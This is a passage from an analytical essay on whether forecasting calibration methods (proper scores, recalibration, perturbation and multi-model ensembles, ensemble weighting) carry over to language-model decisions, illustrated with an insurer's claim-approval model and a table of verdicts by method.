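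With language models, the objection is stronger. Suppose an insurer's model decides a claim with a single word and approves it in 80% of runs at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 it would approve the same claim in 94% of runs, and at temperature 2 in 67%. The insurer has learned nothing new about the claim, so at most one of these figures can be the probability that it is valid. A weather service also chooses the size of its perturbations, but it can compare them with known measurement errors. The insurer has no such measurement for choosing the temperature.

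Repeated sampling is still useful despite the objection. Agreement among answers was the best guide to correctness in Zollo and colleagues' comparison, and the insurer can use labelled claims to convert that agreement into a probability.

The insurer can build something closer to a weather ensemble when it has measured the errors in its inputs. Suppose its scanner misreads the date of damage on 4% of handwritten forms. For a claim dated near the start of a policy, software could run the model on each plausible date and weight each decision by the probability of that date. If only the misread dates reverse the decision, scanning adds about a 4% chance of error. But if scanning causes 20 of the model's 100 daily errors, the ensemble doesn't account for the other 80. ECMWF could fill a similar gap by training its network to supply the missing spread, but nobody has a comparable method that works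 without labels for a language model's misunderstandings of policies and claims.

An operator should therefore copy a forecasting service's records and scoring, and treat the spread of repeated answers as raw material for recalibration.

### Verdict by method

All the methods in the table need a defined event, and nearly all need outcomes to check against, so none covers open-ended chat as a whole.

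| Method | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proper scores | Yes | They use only the probability and the outcome, however the system produced the probability. |
| Base-rate comparison | Yes | It needs only past outcomes. An operator should use a separate, recent base rate for each type of case. |
| Recalibration | Yes, if the labels come from the current model and current kinds of case | A correction fitted before a model change or a storm can make the probabilities worse. |
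| Perturbation ensembles | No, if the operator only repeats the request | Repeated answers vary with the sampling settings and can all contain the same mistake. Measured input errors are a limited exception. |
| Multi-model pooling | Yes, if the models make different mistakes | Agreement between models with shared errors gives false reassurance. |
| Assimilation-style updating | Yes, for measured quantities such as the error rate | Audits give both an estimate and its margin of error. Operators have no similar error estimates for a language model's weights. |
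| Cost–loss decisions | Yes, if the probabilities are right near the threshold | The operator must also know its costs and how often reviewers make mistakes. |
| Tail extrapolation | Only as a rough projection for similar requests, within the range that tests have covered | A few unusual requests, or users who look for weaknesses, can break the pattern. |

The condition for pooling, that forecasts make different errors, is harder for language models to meet than it was for the epidemic teams. Of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated, ten used hospital data, nine used data on people's movements, and seven assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change. Kim and colleagues found that language models from different companies often share errors. AI weather models have a similar weakness, because most of the leading ones learned from the same reconstruction of past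 weather, ERA5. Several of Martin and Lin's interviewees worried that errors in ERA5 could affect all of these models.

An operator who pools models must also decide how to weight them. Epidemic forecasters have compared "trained" ensembles, which give more weight to models that did well recently, with untrained ones, which weight all models equally. For US influenza admissions in 2023–2024, *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (2026) reports that the best trained ensemble had 9% less error than the untrained one at national level and 6% less at state level. Those figures probably overstate what a forecaster could have gained at the time, because they come from the best of several versions, and the next-best version at national level had only 2% less error than the untrained ensemble.

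Weighting can also make an ensemble depend heavily on one member. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022), the trained ensemble for cases performed strongly for many months while it included the forecaster LNQ-ens1. When LNQ-ens1 stopped contributing in June 2021, the weight shifted to another forecaster whose case forecasts were less stable. An insurer that pools rented models faces the same risk whenever a provider retires one. Equal weights are a safer start. Before adopting unequal weights, the insurer should replay past claims with each model removed in turn to see how much accuracy the ensemble would lose.
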